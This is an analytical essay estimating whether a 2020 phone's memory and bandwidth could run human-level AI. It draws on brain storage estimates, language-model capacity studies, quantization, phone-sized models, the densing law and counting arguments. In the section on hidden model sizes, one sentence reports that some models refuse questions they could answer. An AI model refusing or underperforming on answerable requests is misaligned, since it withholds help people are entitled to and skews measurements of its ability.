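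Byrnes gets a higher figure in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* by comparing the brain with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter language model from 2020. He guesses that GPT-3 could shrink to 100 GB with little loss and would still contain 100 times as much as any person knows about grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip, insects and so on. One person's knowledge of these things would therefore take up about 1 GB. He thinks at least 10% of the cortex mainly stores this kind of knowledge, so the whole cortex would store about 10 GB. A person would have to learn 100 bits per second for 25 years to accumulate that much. Byrnes finds this rate rather high, and it is 50 times Landauer's estimate.

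In June 2024 Byrnes raised the figure to 100 GB to account for people with exceptional memories. One of them, Kim Peek, reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes thinks this much English text might compress to about 3 GB, but Peek also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress. Byrnes regards 100 GB as a safer upper limit and still gives 75% odds that a gaming PC is enough. However, a system that needed 100 GB would not fit in the 24 GB of memory on the RTX 4090, the graphics card he has in mind.

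Peek's case is better evidence of how much a brain can store than of how much memory intelligence requires. A commenter on Byrnes's post describes Peek as more like a database, since he drew few connections between the things he had read. Most scientists and engineers do their work without having memorised nearly as much.

### How much a language model can store

A neural network needs several bits of memory to store one bit of knowledge. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how much information the facts contained. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits did not change this capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

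In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues measured how much models can store by training them on random strings of bits, which have no patterns to learn and so can be predicted only by memorising them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter, and doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits barely raised that figure.

With these rates, the phone's 5 GB of free memory can hold roughly the following:

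| Parameters | Bits stored per parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion at 8 bits | 2 | 10¹⁰ bits |
| 10 billion at 4 bits | 0.7 | 7×10⁹ bits |
| 2.5 billion at 16 bits | 3.6 | 9×10⁹ bits |

Rounding parameters more coarsely lets the phone hold more of them, but it doesn't let the phone store more facts, at least with the method that Allen-Zhu and Li used. In all three cases the phone could store seven to ten times Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers.

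Byrnes's 10 GB is a file size, which he derived from the size of a compressed GPT-3. It corresponds to a tenth of that model, or 17.5 billion parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, these hold at most 3.5×10¹⁰ bits (4.4 GB), which is 3.5 times what the phone could store. These experiments measure memory for facts and random data, and the storage needed for a skill such as planning an experiment could follow a different rule.

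### Why the synapse count is so much larger

The synapse-based estimate of 4.7×10¹⁴ bits is 470,000 times Landauer's figure and about 6,000 times Byrnes's original 10 GB. If Byrnes's original estimate is right, the brain uses about 1,000 synapses for each bit it has learned.

Duplicated circuits account for some of this. The primary visual cortex consists of perhaps hundreds of thousands of small columns, each responsible for a tiny part of the visual field. Byrnes thinks each column has to learn to detect edges separately, whereas artificial networks for images usually store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. Visual cortex makes up only 18% of the cortex, though, and he admits he has no such tidy explanation for most of the cortex.

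A computer engineer objected in a comment on the post that processors working in parallel each need their own copy of a program, so a computer would need duplicates too. The small caches inside a chip do hold separate copies, but a phone has far fewer processing units than the brain has columns, and they can all load the same copy from main memory.

Synapses calculate as well as store information, so the brain can't fetch one stored number for use in many places, as a computer does. Byrnes suggests that if 1,000 different calculations need the same fact, the brain may need 1,000 synapses to hold it. He also cites a model in which about ten neighbouring synapses must act together to make one working connection.

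Finally, spare capacity may help with learning. After first publishing his estimate, Byrnes came to picture the cortex as holding a small model of the world that a person believes, along with a vast number of unlikely hypotheses in case evidence builds up for one of them. This would explain why engineers often get better results by training a large network and then compressing it than by training a small one. Landauer made a related suggestion in 1986, that people may retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because their brains have far more capacity than the facts require.

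Only some of these reasons apply to a phone. A chip can reuse one copy of an edge detector and doesn't need extra synapses to make up for dying neurons. But if spare capacity is what lets people learn from few examples, a human-level AI may need it too, since learning unfamiliar tasks is part of the definition. Byrnes considers continuous learning essential. He guesses that fewer than 1% of the spikes reaching synapses involve tracking unlikely hypotheses, and that the rest could use a much smaller, compressed store. A phone would then read the large store less often, but would still need room for it.

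### The objection that compact memory costs more computation

Jacob Cannell criticised a draft of the estimate, arguing, in Byrnes's paraphrase, that compressing human memory would greatly increase the computation needed to use it. A commenter on the post illustrates the trade-off with three-dimensional scenes. A small neural network can store a scene compactly but has to use all its parameters to work out the colour of any one point, whereas a much larger table can look it up in a few steps. The commenter argues that the brain resembles the table, so the small amount of information in the brain is a poor guide to the size of an efficient program.

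Byrnes replies that the brain doesn't seem to save computation compared with GPT-3. He estimates that GPT-3 needs 3×10¹¹ operations to process one token and learn from it, and he treats this as roughly equivalent to a thought lasting 0.3 seconds. If the brain performs 10¹⁴ operations per second and a tenth of the cortex does similar work, that thought takes

10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 0.3 = 3×10¹² operations,

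ten times as many as GPT-3 uses.

The comparison can easily favor the brain instead. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter, GPT-3 needs about 10¹² operations to learn from a token. If the brain performs only 10¹³ operations per second, as Byrnes's own preferred values imply, the thought takes only 3×10¹¹. GPT-3 would then need more than three times as many operations as the brain. Byrnes points out that a lower figure for the brain would also reduce the processing power an AI needs, which helps his case for a gaming PC. But it doesn't show how much memory the AI needs, and equating one token with one thought is only a guess.

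Cannell also found it implausible that GPT-3 could contain 100 times as much linguistic information as a person, because people are more capable. Byrnes thinks people's advantage is that they can work out how to do unfamiliar things, which depends more on how they learn than on what they have stored.

Another commenter says that the estimate assumes its conclusion, because it presumes that a 2022 language model already stores everything human-level language requires, and the required capacity is the hardest part of the question. Byrnes asks in reply what the missing hundreds of gigabytes would contain. Programs that recognise speech, interpret images or control robots do at least a decent job, and he believes that each could be compressed to less than 1 GB. The commenter suggests that the brain may store the results of extensive advance processing, such as relationships between pairs of facts,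 to guide later behaviour.

Neither side can prove its case from existing systems. A program that does a task decently may lack the part that needs most of the memory, but the commenter has no measurement showing that such a part exists. Byrnes lists confusion about memory among the main ways he could be badly wrong, in which case an AI might need 10 to 100 TB.

He may also have underestimated the memory needed for short-term data, such as how recently each neuron fired. He considers this minor because the neocortex has only about 20 billion neurons. But one byte per neuron would take 20 GB, four times the phone's free memory and twice his original estimate for everything a person has learned. A program that doesn't represent individual neurons could avoid storing most of this data.

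### Reading the memory fast enough

The processor must also be able to read the stored data in time. The table shows how long one complete reading takes at the phone's 40 GB/s and the RTX 4090's 1,008 GB/s. The times for the larger stores are what each device would take if it had enough memory at its usual speed.

| Estimate | Size | Multiple of the phone's free memory | Phone | RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
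| Landauer | 125 MB | 1/40 | 0.003 seconds | 0.0001 seconds |
| Byrnes, 2023 | 10 GB | 2 | 0.25 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| Byrnes, 2024 | 100 GB | 20 | 2.5 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 10¹⁴ synapses at 4.7 bits | 59 TB | 12,000 | 25 minutes | 1 minute |
| 29 bytes per synapse | 2.5 PB (petabytes) | 500,000 | 17 hours | 41 minutes |

The RTX 4090 can read 10 GB about 100 times a second, while the phone could read it only four times a second. Byrnes thinks the RTX 4090 is very likely fast enough for human-speed thought, though he has no rigorous argument for this.

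The spike count gives some idea of how much this difference matters. Suppose 10¹³ spikes reach synapses each second and each one uses a single bit of a 10 GB store. Each bit is then used about 125 times a second on average. The RTX 4090 could fetch a bit from memory almost every time it is used, but the phone would have to use each fetched bit in about 30 calculations. This is feasible if those calculations happen at the same time, as when an edge detector scans an image, but much harder if each depends on the result of the last.

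A program may not need to read everything it has stored. Byrnes describes someone who looks at a painting and sees no resemblance to anything until a friend mentions a silly drawing from their school days. If the brain compared each new sight with everything in memory, the person wouldn't need the reminder. He infers that most of a person's memory is dormant at any moment and becomes active only when a current thought points to it. If a tenth of a 10 GB store were active, the phone could read that tenth 40 times a second.

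Estimates at the other extreme assume that everything is active all the time. One critic starts with 2.5 PB, or 29 bytes for each of 8.6×10¹³ synapses, to cover its strength, its connections and the temporary values used in learning. He assumes that a computer must read all of it 1,000 times a second, because any neuron might have to fire at any moment:

(2.5×10¹⁵) × 1,000 = 2.5×10¹⁸ bytes per second.

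An A100 reads about 2×10¹² bytes per second, so he concludes that matching one brain takes 1.25 million of them.

Most of this reading is unnecessary if the program looks up a synapse only when a spike reaches it, as in Carlsmith's count. If spikes reach synapses 10¹⁴ times per second and each lookup reads one byte, the program has to read 10¹⁴ bytes per second, which about 50 A100s can do. The critic's figure is 25,000 times as high because he assumes the program reads 29 times as much data per synapse, about 860 times as often. The lower figure assumes that the program stores the synapses in an order that lets the chips read long stretches of memory at once, since fetching scattered bytes is much slower.

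Fifty A100s would still be too few, because together they have only 4 TB of memory. Storing 10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each takes 100 TB, or 1,250 A100s. The engineer who commented on Byrnes's post reached a similar figure of 960 A100s for a brain with 68 TB of synapses, and also concluded that memory is the bottleneck. It would take 20,000 phones to hold the same 100 TB in their free memory, though 2,500 would provide enough bandwidth.

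### Flash storage and the internet

If most memory is dormant, the phone could keep it in flash storage and load parts of it when the program needs them. The reference phone has 128 GB of flash, enough for Byrnes's 100 GB if little else is stored there. Reading all 100 GB at 2 GB/s would take 50 seconds, but the phone could fetch 0.6 GB in 0.3 seconds, which is less time than people often take to recall a name.

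This works only if the program can identify which data to fetch. It would need an index in main memory that maps the current thought to the relevant data. Related data would also have to be stored close together, because flash is much slower at reading small scattered pieces. The engineer proposes a system of many specialised networks that loads only those the current task requires. The phone would take two seconds to load a 4 GB network, which is acceptable between tasks but not between words. An ordinary language model is poorly suited to this because it uses all its active parameters for every token.

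Text like Peek's 9,000 books is easy to download, so matching his feats of memory need not raise the memory requirement if the phone is allowed to look things up online. But the 3-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would take at least four minutes to read a 200,000-token book, and without enough background knowledge, the program might not understand the book or identify it as relevant in the first place.

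## Comparing the phone with AI systems that already exist

Estimates based on the brain depend on how closely a program has to imitate neurons. Running language models and testing what they can do avoids that question. By late 2026, a model small enough to fit in a 2020 phone's memory could answer most of the questions on a difficult science test. The largest models available for download were more than a hundred times too big for that memory.

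### Models small enough for a phone

The models in the table would fit, or nearly fit, in the reference phone's 5 GB of free memory. The last column gives the bandwidth ceiling, the fastest the phone could generate text if it read the whole model from memory for every token.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Size | Maximum speed on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM3-1.7B | Liquid AI | 1.7 billion | about 1 GB | 40 tokens/s |
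| Gemma 4 E2B | Google | about 2 billion active | 1.3 GB | 31 tokens/s |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Google | about 4 billion active | 2.5 GB | 16 tokens/s |
| Bonsai 27B, 1-bit version | PrismML | 27 billion | 3.9 GB | 10 tokens/s |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Alibaba | 9 billion | 4.5 GB at exactly 4 bits | 9 tokens/s |

The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 puts free agentic AI on your phone* reports that E2B needs a phone with 6 GB of installed memory and E4B needs 8 GB. The reference phone meets both requirements, but the standard iPhone 12 has 4 GB, which is too little for either model.

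Bonsai is a tighter fit. PrismML designed it for the iPhone 17 Pro, which has 12 GB of memory. According to The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model*, PrismML found that a single app can use only about 6 GB of that. If an 8 GB phone also let an app use half its memory, Bonsai would have 4 GB, which leaves almost no room for its record of the conversation.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI systems, publishes the most systematic independent tests of phone-sized models. *Consumer Inference Systems* covers models that fit in 8 GB of memory, including the memory for a conversation of about 8,000 tokens. It measures their speed on an iPhone 17 Pro and a Galaxy S26 Ultra, both with 12 GB, so the results don't carry over directly to a 2020 phone. Liquid AI, which makes some of the models, collects the speed data, though Artificial Analysis says it has independently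 validated the process.

The speed test times how long a phone takes to read 1,024 tokens and write 256. For LFM3-1.7B on the reference phone, the minimum times are

- reading: 1,024 × 2 × (1.7×10⁹) ÷ (5×10¹²) ≈ 0.7 seconds
- writing: 256 ÷ 40 = 6.4 seconds

or about seven seconds in total. Reading the same text with Bonsai takes at least 11 seconds, because compressing its parameters doesn't reduce their number, and each one still takes part in the calculation for every token.

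Hard questions take much longer because models often write out long reasoning before they answer. One version of Artificial Analysis's tests limits each attempt to 16,000 tokens. On the reference phone, LFM3 would take nearly seven minutes to use that many, while Bonsai would take 26 minutes and about 12% of the battery.

### How quantization and distillation work

Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits. Developers usually start with 16 bits per parameter, so a 27-billion-parameter model takes 54 GB. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) puts a good 4-bit version of that model at 18 GB. Exactly 4 bits per parameter would take 13.5 GB, but such versions usually keep some parameters at higher precision. If Qwen3.5-9B shrank by the same proportion, it would take 6 GB and wouldn't fit in the phone's free memory.

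The smallest version of Bonsai goes much further and allows each parameter only two values, −1 and +1. Each group of parameters shares one 16-bit number, called a scale, which sets how large those values are. As a simple illustration, take a group of four parameters:

0.31, −0.12, 0.05, −0.44.

Their average size, ignoring the signs, is 0.23. If that is the scale, the stored group becomes

0.23, −0.23, 0.23, −0.23.

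Individual values can change a lot (0.05 is now more than four times as large), but each step of a neural network adds up many products, so some of the errors cancel. PrismML reports an average of 1.125 bits per parameter, which implies groups of 128 parameters. Each parameter takes one bit for its sign plus a 128th of the 16-bit scale. A larger version of Bonsai also allows parameters to be zero. Storing one of three values takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and adding the scale brings this to 1.71 bits per parameter, or 5.9 GB in total.

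Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the output of a larger one, the teacher. At each point in a text, the teacher can give a probability for every possible next token. If it gives "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 8% as the capital of Australia, the student learns the right answer and also that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Paris. Developers can also have the teacher write worked solutions and train the student on those. Both methods require training the large model first.

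### Which abilities survive

LFM3-1.7B was one of the newest small models in late 2026. *スマホで動くローカルAIが進化*, an article on the Japanese technology site ASCII.jp, uses scores from Liquid AI to compare it with Qwen3.5-9B, which has five times as many parameters.

| Test | What it measures | LFM3-1.7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL V4 | Choosing and calling software tools | 71.4 | 62.8 |
| WebArena-Verified | Carrying out tasks on websites | 38.4 | 28.9 |
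| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 63.4 | 80.4 |
| RULER 128K | Finding information in a long text | 65.6 | 87.1 |

The smaller model does better at using tools, which is what Liquid AI designed it for. ASCII.jp suggests it for jobs with a set procedure, such as sorting email or managing a calendar. It does much worse on science questions and long texts. It beats the larger model on website tasks but still scores below 40%.

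Bonsai's strengths differ from LFM3's. It is a compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, and it averages 76.1 on PrismML's own set of 15 benchmarks, compared with 85.0 for the original. Its maths and coding scores barely drop. The losses are larger in understanding images, following instructions and using tools, and tool use is LFM3's main strength. An ordinary compressed version of the same model scores only 72.7 despite taking up 9.4 GB. How developers shrink a model and what they train it to do therefore matter a great deal, and a drop in one small model's ability doesn't prove that the ability needs more memory.

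PrismML describes Bonsai as keeping 90% of the original model's performance, but Bonsai misses 23.9 points out of 100, 59% more than the original's 15.0. Such differences could matter more in long tasks, where one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. If a task has 100 steps and every step must succeed, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of the time, and one that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 13% of the time. People and some AI systems can notice and correct their mistakes, and this calculation exaggerates the effect for them.

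Factual knowledge depends more consistently on size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested language models on 1,400 questions ranging from well-known facts to very obscure ones, such as the founding years of little-known institutions and the research fields of rarely cited scientists. It left out questions that a model could answer by reasoning. Across 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of size, which accounted for 91% of the variation in scores.

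### A trillion-parameter model on the phone

Mistral Large 4 is a large model from the French company Mistral, which released its parameters for download on 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Mistral says the model has the highest score of any Western model of this kind on Artificial Analysis's general index, though Chinese models score higher.

Mistral (2026) describes a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active. Many of the model's parameters belong to 128 networks called experts. For each token, the model selects four experts and also uses one shared expert.

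At a readable speed of 20 tokens per second, running it takes

2 × (5.2×10¹⁰) × 20 ≈ 2.1×10¹² operations per second.

The reference phone can sustain more than twice that. But at 4 bits each, the parameters occupy

(1.05×10¹²) × 0.5 bytes = 525 GB,

which is 66 times the phone's installed memory and 105 times what is free for an AI. It is also four times the phone's flash storage.

Even with enough memory, the phone would be slow. It would have to read 26 GB of active parameters from memory for each token, so at 40 GB/s it could write at most 1.5 tokens per second, although its processor could do the arithmetic for 48. If it had enough flash to hold the model and read the active parameters from there, each token would take 13 seconds.

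Compressing all of Mistral Large 4's parameters to 1.125 bits each, as PrismML did with its much smaller model, would reduce their total size to 148 GB. That is still 30 times the phone's free memory, and nobody has shown that Mistral Large 4 would work well at that precision. In Mistral's examples, it runs on eight graphics processors.

The inactive experts have to stay in memory, and they seem to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. Li found that among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in factual scores and active parameters for 41%. A phone version would have to store those facts elsewhere or do without them.

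### The hidden sizes of commercial models

The same calculation isn't possible for most leading commercial models, because their developers don't disclose parameter counts. The models run on the developers' computers, and customers receive only the answers to their questions. Outsiders can estimate a model's size from its speed and price, but these also depend on the hardware, how many customers share it and how the developer has compressed the model. Li puts the uncertainty of these estimates at a factor of two or more.

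Li's own method infers a model's size from its factual knowledge. Storing more facts requires more parameters, so a model that does better on obscure questions is probably larger. Li fits this relationship on models of known size and uses it to estimate the size of closed ones. The results are rough, with a 90% range of about a factor of three in each direction, so an estimate of 2 trillion parameters means roughly 700 billion to 6 trillion. Some models also refuse to answer questions they could get right, which makes them look smaller.

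Li finds that several closed models are plausibly larger than the largest open model he tested, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up 800 GB. However, developers may be able to get the same performance from a smaller model.

### How quickly the required size has fallen

Newer models often match older ones that are much larger. To measure this trend, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, defined a model's capability density as

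density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters.

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same test scores. If a model with 4 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 8 billion, its density is 8 divided by 4, or 2.

The team calculated the density of 29 openly available models using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. From 2023 to late 2024, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM, a 2.4-billion-parameter model from February 2024, matched or beat Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model from September 2023.

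Compression probably doesn't explain the trend. Xiao and colleagues found that distillation and pruning (removing parameters from a trained network) usually lower a model's density. For example, if pruning cuts a model from 8 to 4 billion parameters and its effective parameter count falls from 16 to 6 billion, the model becomes easier to run, but its density drops from 2 to 1.5.

Other measures that don't track size directly also show rapid progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, because of better algorithms but also competition and cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) states that better training methods and data make models three times cheaper to develop each year. The forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests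 a much higher figure for matching abilities that a larger system already has.

A commenter on that post explains why such figures have become harder to compare. Training compute used to be a good measure of the resources needed to reach a given ability, but a reasoning model can now make up for less training by doing more computation each time it answers. A phone is poorly suited to this because it generates text so slowly.

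### Extending the trend to a phone

At 4 bits each, 10 billion parameters would fill the reference phone's 5 GB. Mistral Large 4 has 105 times as many. If density keeps doubling every 3.3 months, a model that fits on the phone would match its scores after

log₂ 105 × 3.3 ≈ 22 months,

or in about September 2028. The next table shows how long a 105-fold improvement would take at each of the published rates. Only the densing law, in the second row, concerns model size, so the other rows assume that size falls as fast as the quantity listed.

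| Source | Quantity that falls | Reduction per year | Time for a 105-fold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | Training compute for a given ability | 60 times | 1.1 years |
| Xiao and colleagues | Parameters for given test scores | 12 times | 1.8 years |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of a given score | 5 to 10 times | 2.0 to 2.9 years |
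| Epoch AI | Cost of developing a model | 3 times | 4.2 years |

Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. According to a copy of its analysis on Longterm Wiki, the gap is 6 to 12 months for models of up to 40 billion parameters running on an RTX 5090, which costs under $2,500. The phone has room for a quarter as many parameters. Under the densing law, making up that factor of four takes two doublings of capability per parameter, or nearly seven months. The phone would then be 13 to 19 months behind the leading models on the same benchmarks.

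These calculations show when a phone might match particular scores. Using them to estimate a date for human-level AI would require knowing how large a human-level model would be, and nobody has such a model yet. If one existed with 10 trillion parameters, it would take ten doublings, or 33 months, to fit on the phone.

### Doubts about the trend

This trend can't continue for five years if models are to know English as well as an adult does. Halving in size every 3.3 months would make models nearly 300,000 times smaller over that period, so a 10-billion-parameter model would shrink to about 34,000 parameters. At 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, it could store about 68,000 bits, less than 1% of the 12.5 million that Mollica and Piantadosi estimate an adult has learned about English.

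Progress may also have been slower than the densing law suggests. Li illustrates the law with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge. That is a tenfold reduction in size in about three years, but the law predicts a reduction of more than 1,000-fold. The 2026 model could be well ahead on other tests, so this comparison doesn't refute the law, but the measured rate of progress depends heavily on the example chosen.

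Part of the difficulty is in how Xiao and colleagues calculate effective size. They model a network's prediction error as

error = a × N^(−α) + b × D^(−β),

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to data. More parameters reduce the first term and more training data reduces the second. To find a model's effective size, they fix the reference model's training data at 1 trillion tokens and solve for N:

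N = [(error − b × (10¹²)^(−β)) ÷ a]^(−1/α).

The second term is then the lowest error that a reference model of any size can reach. A small model trained on much more data can approach this minimum, and as it does, its calculated effective size grows without limit. If α were 0.3, each halving of the gap between the model's error and the minimum would multiply its effective size by about ten. Some of the rise in density may therefore reflect longer training, which makes a model better for its size but costs more to produce.

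The team's reference models are also small, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, so effective sizes in the billions are extrapolations. The law follows the highest density at each date, which is likely to rise partly by chance as developers release more models, even if the typical model doesn't improve. Some members of the team work for ModelBest, which develops MiniCPM, so they have an interest in showing that small models can do well.

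All five benchmarks Epoch used are public, so their questions can leak into training data, and a model that has seen the answers will appear more capable than it is. Developers can also train for a particular kind of test without copying its questions. Epoch notes that small open models are more likely than large ones to be tuned for specific benchmarks, so the real gap between a gaming PC and the leading models may be longer than the one it measured.

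Benchmarks also miss much of what "human-level" means. Artificial Analysis's phone tests cover tool use, instruction following, factual knowledge, science and maths, but none of them tests whether a model can learn an unfamiliar job over several weeks. *Is it possible to prevent AGI?* argues, largely from small models' skill in conversation, that ordinary computers are much more powerful than AI requires. But a model can be convincing in conversation and still fail most of the website tasks in WebArena-Verified. The author also suggests that language models may be an inefficient use of a computer, which is a reason not to treat their failures as a limit on the hardware.

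When small models learn from large ones, their progress depends on someone building the large ones. This doesn't weaken the case that a suitable program could exist, because the small model runs without the large one once it is trained. But phone-sized models can lag behind the leading models for a long time without anyone having found a way to reach new abilities at that size. Their efficiency gains are therefore a poor guide to how small the first human-level system could be.

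### The minimum size set by knowledge

Li argues that the densing law applies to skills but not to facts. A better training method may produce a shorter procedure for solving equations, but the founding year of an obscure university can't be deduced and has to be stored. Storing it takes about 9 bits if the only other information is that the year lies between 1500 and 2025. Li divides a model's parameters into those for facts, procedures and language, and expects progress to shrink only the last two.

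To test this, he examined 100 open models with known release dates. If knowledge had followed the densing law, accuracy would have risen by about 15 percentage points per year among models of the same size. The measured rise was 1.6 points per year, too small to distinguish from zero. However, the result comes from a single-author preprint, and he deliberately focused his questions on facts that are hard to compress.

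A phone-sized model is therefore unlikely to know everything a trillion-parameter model knows, but human-level AI doesn't require that, because no person knows it all either. Thomas Landauer estimated that a person remembers about 10⁹ bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model could store that in 500 million parameters, a twentieth of what the phone can hold. A model that could look facts up would need to store even less. Li cites work by Mallen and colleagues in which models that failed to recall less popular facts did better when they could retrieve them. Gemma 4's phone app can already search Wikipedia with an internet connection.

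Li's results thus limit how much of a large model's knowledge can fit on a phone. They don't set a minimum number of parameters for skills such as planning an experiment or learning a new job, and nobody knows how many those skills need.

### What chess suggests about the minimum

Chess shows how little hardware a task may need once people find the right program. A very small network turned out to be enough, although people once thought chess tested the whole intellect. In his 2018 remark about chess and insect brains, Christiano used this example to question assumptions about other intellectual work.

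In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes says he thinks a network with fewer than 50 million parameters can beat any person at chess if it is built in the style of AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself. A honeybee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses. If one parameter corresponds to one synapse, the chess network is less than a twentieth of the size of the bee's brain.

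At one byte per parameter, the network would take up 50 MB, or 1% of the phone's free memory. Networks of this kind apply most of their parameters to each of the board's 64 squares, so evaluating one position takes roughly

2 × (5×10⁷) × 64 = 6.4×10⁹ operations.

At its sustained speed, the phone could evaluate nearly 800 positions per second.

The chess program needs much less storage than a bee's brain but may need more computation. If a bee's synapses each receive 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and each spike takes 1 to 100 operations, as in Carlsmith's estimate for people, the bee's brain does 10⁸ to 10¹¹ operations per second. Evaluating one chess position per second falls within that range, but evaluating 800 per second exceeds it.

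Christiano suggested that AI systems about as sophisticated as crows could do a significant part of human intellectual work. He thought science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better. In his view, a system only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, might conceivably outdo people at both.

But chess is an unusually favourable case because its rules are fixed, the whole situation is visible on the board, and a program can generate as many practice games as it needs. A scientist has to decide which problem to work on, draw on knowledge of many fields and wait for experiments to finish. Byrnes, whose estimates are among the lowest, doesn't expect the computing power needed for science to shrink as it did for chess. He thinks that most proposals for a better design than the brain's either describe what the brain already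 does or would work less well. He guesses that leaving out functions an AI doesn't need, such as smell, would reduce the computing power required by only about a factor of two.

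## Judging whether hardware can be called sufficient when the program is unknown

A phone can play chess better than any person because people found a suitable program. Nobody has found one for human-level AI, so nobody can test directly whether a phone could run such a program.

Hardware is sufficient if at least one program reaches human level on it. One working program would therefore prove a phone sufficient, even if many others had failed. Proving a phone insufficient would require ruling out every program that fits on it, including those nobody has thought of.

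One can also prove hardware sufficient without having the program, by showing that such a program must exist and that running it takes no more than a certain amount of computation. The brain seems to provide such a proof, because it does human-level work by physical processes, and AI pioneer John McCarthy's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) points out that people can program a computer to simulate any kind of machine. If simulating a brain in enough detail takes a certain number of operations per second, human-level AI can't require more than that.

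This limit shows that the phone is sufficient only if the phone can run the simulation, which takes memory and bandwidth as well as compute. By the lowest estimate, the phone's peak speed matches the brain's, but a copy of every synapse would need 10,000 times the phone's free memory. The existence of brains therefore doesn't prove that a phone is sufficient. A human-level program for a phone would have to be far more compact than such a copy, and the reasons to think one is possible are indirect.

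### Why nobody can prove that a phone is too weak

No procedure can find the smallest program for any given task, so researchers cannot settle the question by comparing the smallest human-level program with the phone. McCarthy notes that proving a program is the shortest for its task, or even close to the shortest, is an unsolvable problem. Ruling out a shorter program requires knowing what it would eventually do, and some programs keep running with no sign of whether they will ever finish.

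That result concerns computers with unlimited memory. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* observes that people can prove more about a real computer, whose memory is finite. In principle, someone could try every possible pattern of bits in a phone's memory and watch what each one does. But 5 GB is 4×10¹⁰ bits, so the number of patterns is 2 to the power of 4×10¹⁰, which has about 12 billion digits. Even for the 64 KB of a Commodore 64, the number of patterns has about 158,000 digits.

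In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon found a way to prove that tasks are hard without examining programs one by one. He counted the tasks, counted the small circuits, and showed that there are far too few circuits to go round. The same reasoning works for a phone. Take tasks that turn a list of yes-or-no inputs into a single yes or no. With 36 inputs there are

2³⁶ ≈ 6.9×10¹⁰

possible lists. A task can assign either answer to each list, so there are 2 to the power of 6.9×10¹⁰ different tasks. The phone's free memory has only 2 to the power of 4×10¹⁰ possible contents, and each of them can perform at most one of these tasks. Almost all tasks with 36 inputs are therefore beyond any program that fits in 5 GB.

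This argument doesn't identify any of the impossible tasks. It also applies to the brain. If synapses store 4.7×10¹⁴ bits, a brain can't perform most tasks with 49 inputs, yet people recognise faces from far more than 49 points of light. The tasks people can do must have regularities that allow much shorter methods. Counting can't show how short those methods are, so it sets no minimum hardware requirement for human-level AI.

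Complexity theory, the study of how the work in a calculation grows with the size of the problem, doesn't set a minimum hardware requirement either. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* examines the claim that AI will never be much more capable than people because many useful problems become intractable as they grow. It replies that the theorems usually concern exact answers in the worst case and leave out constant factors such as the speed of the hardware. For example, no known method quickly finds the shortest route through every large list of cities, but people have found the exact answer for 85,900 cities. By 2007 they also had a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. A person planning a trip or an experiment rarely needs the exact best answer, so the difficulty of finding it is a poor guide to the hardware that planning requires.

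### Limits that do hold

Some modest minimum requirements don't depend on the program. A computer that can't retrieve outside information must have enough memory to store all the knowledge the task requires, and it must be fast enough to read the input the task depends on.

*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, by Joshua Cogliati, uses limits of this kind to look for computers too small to be dangerous. Cogliati compares the problem to nuclear criticality safety, which engineers use to determine how much uranium they can safely keep together. He would like a similar rule for deciding whether a computer is safe based on its design, speed, memory and running time. He thinks even a rule that covered only some computers would be useful.

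His safest case is the Commodore 64, which has 65,536 bytes of memory. A plain list of 10,000 common English words takes 75,880 bytes, before any definitions. The machine also couldn't hold the start and end states of a simulation of 1,000 particles at 72 bytes each. The word list is a weak argument by itself, because a program could compress it, but Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate of what an adult knows about English strengthens it. Their central figure of 12.5 million bits is 1.6 MB, 24 times the Commodore's memory, and even their lowest figure, 100 KB, is more than the machine could hold.

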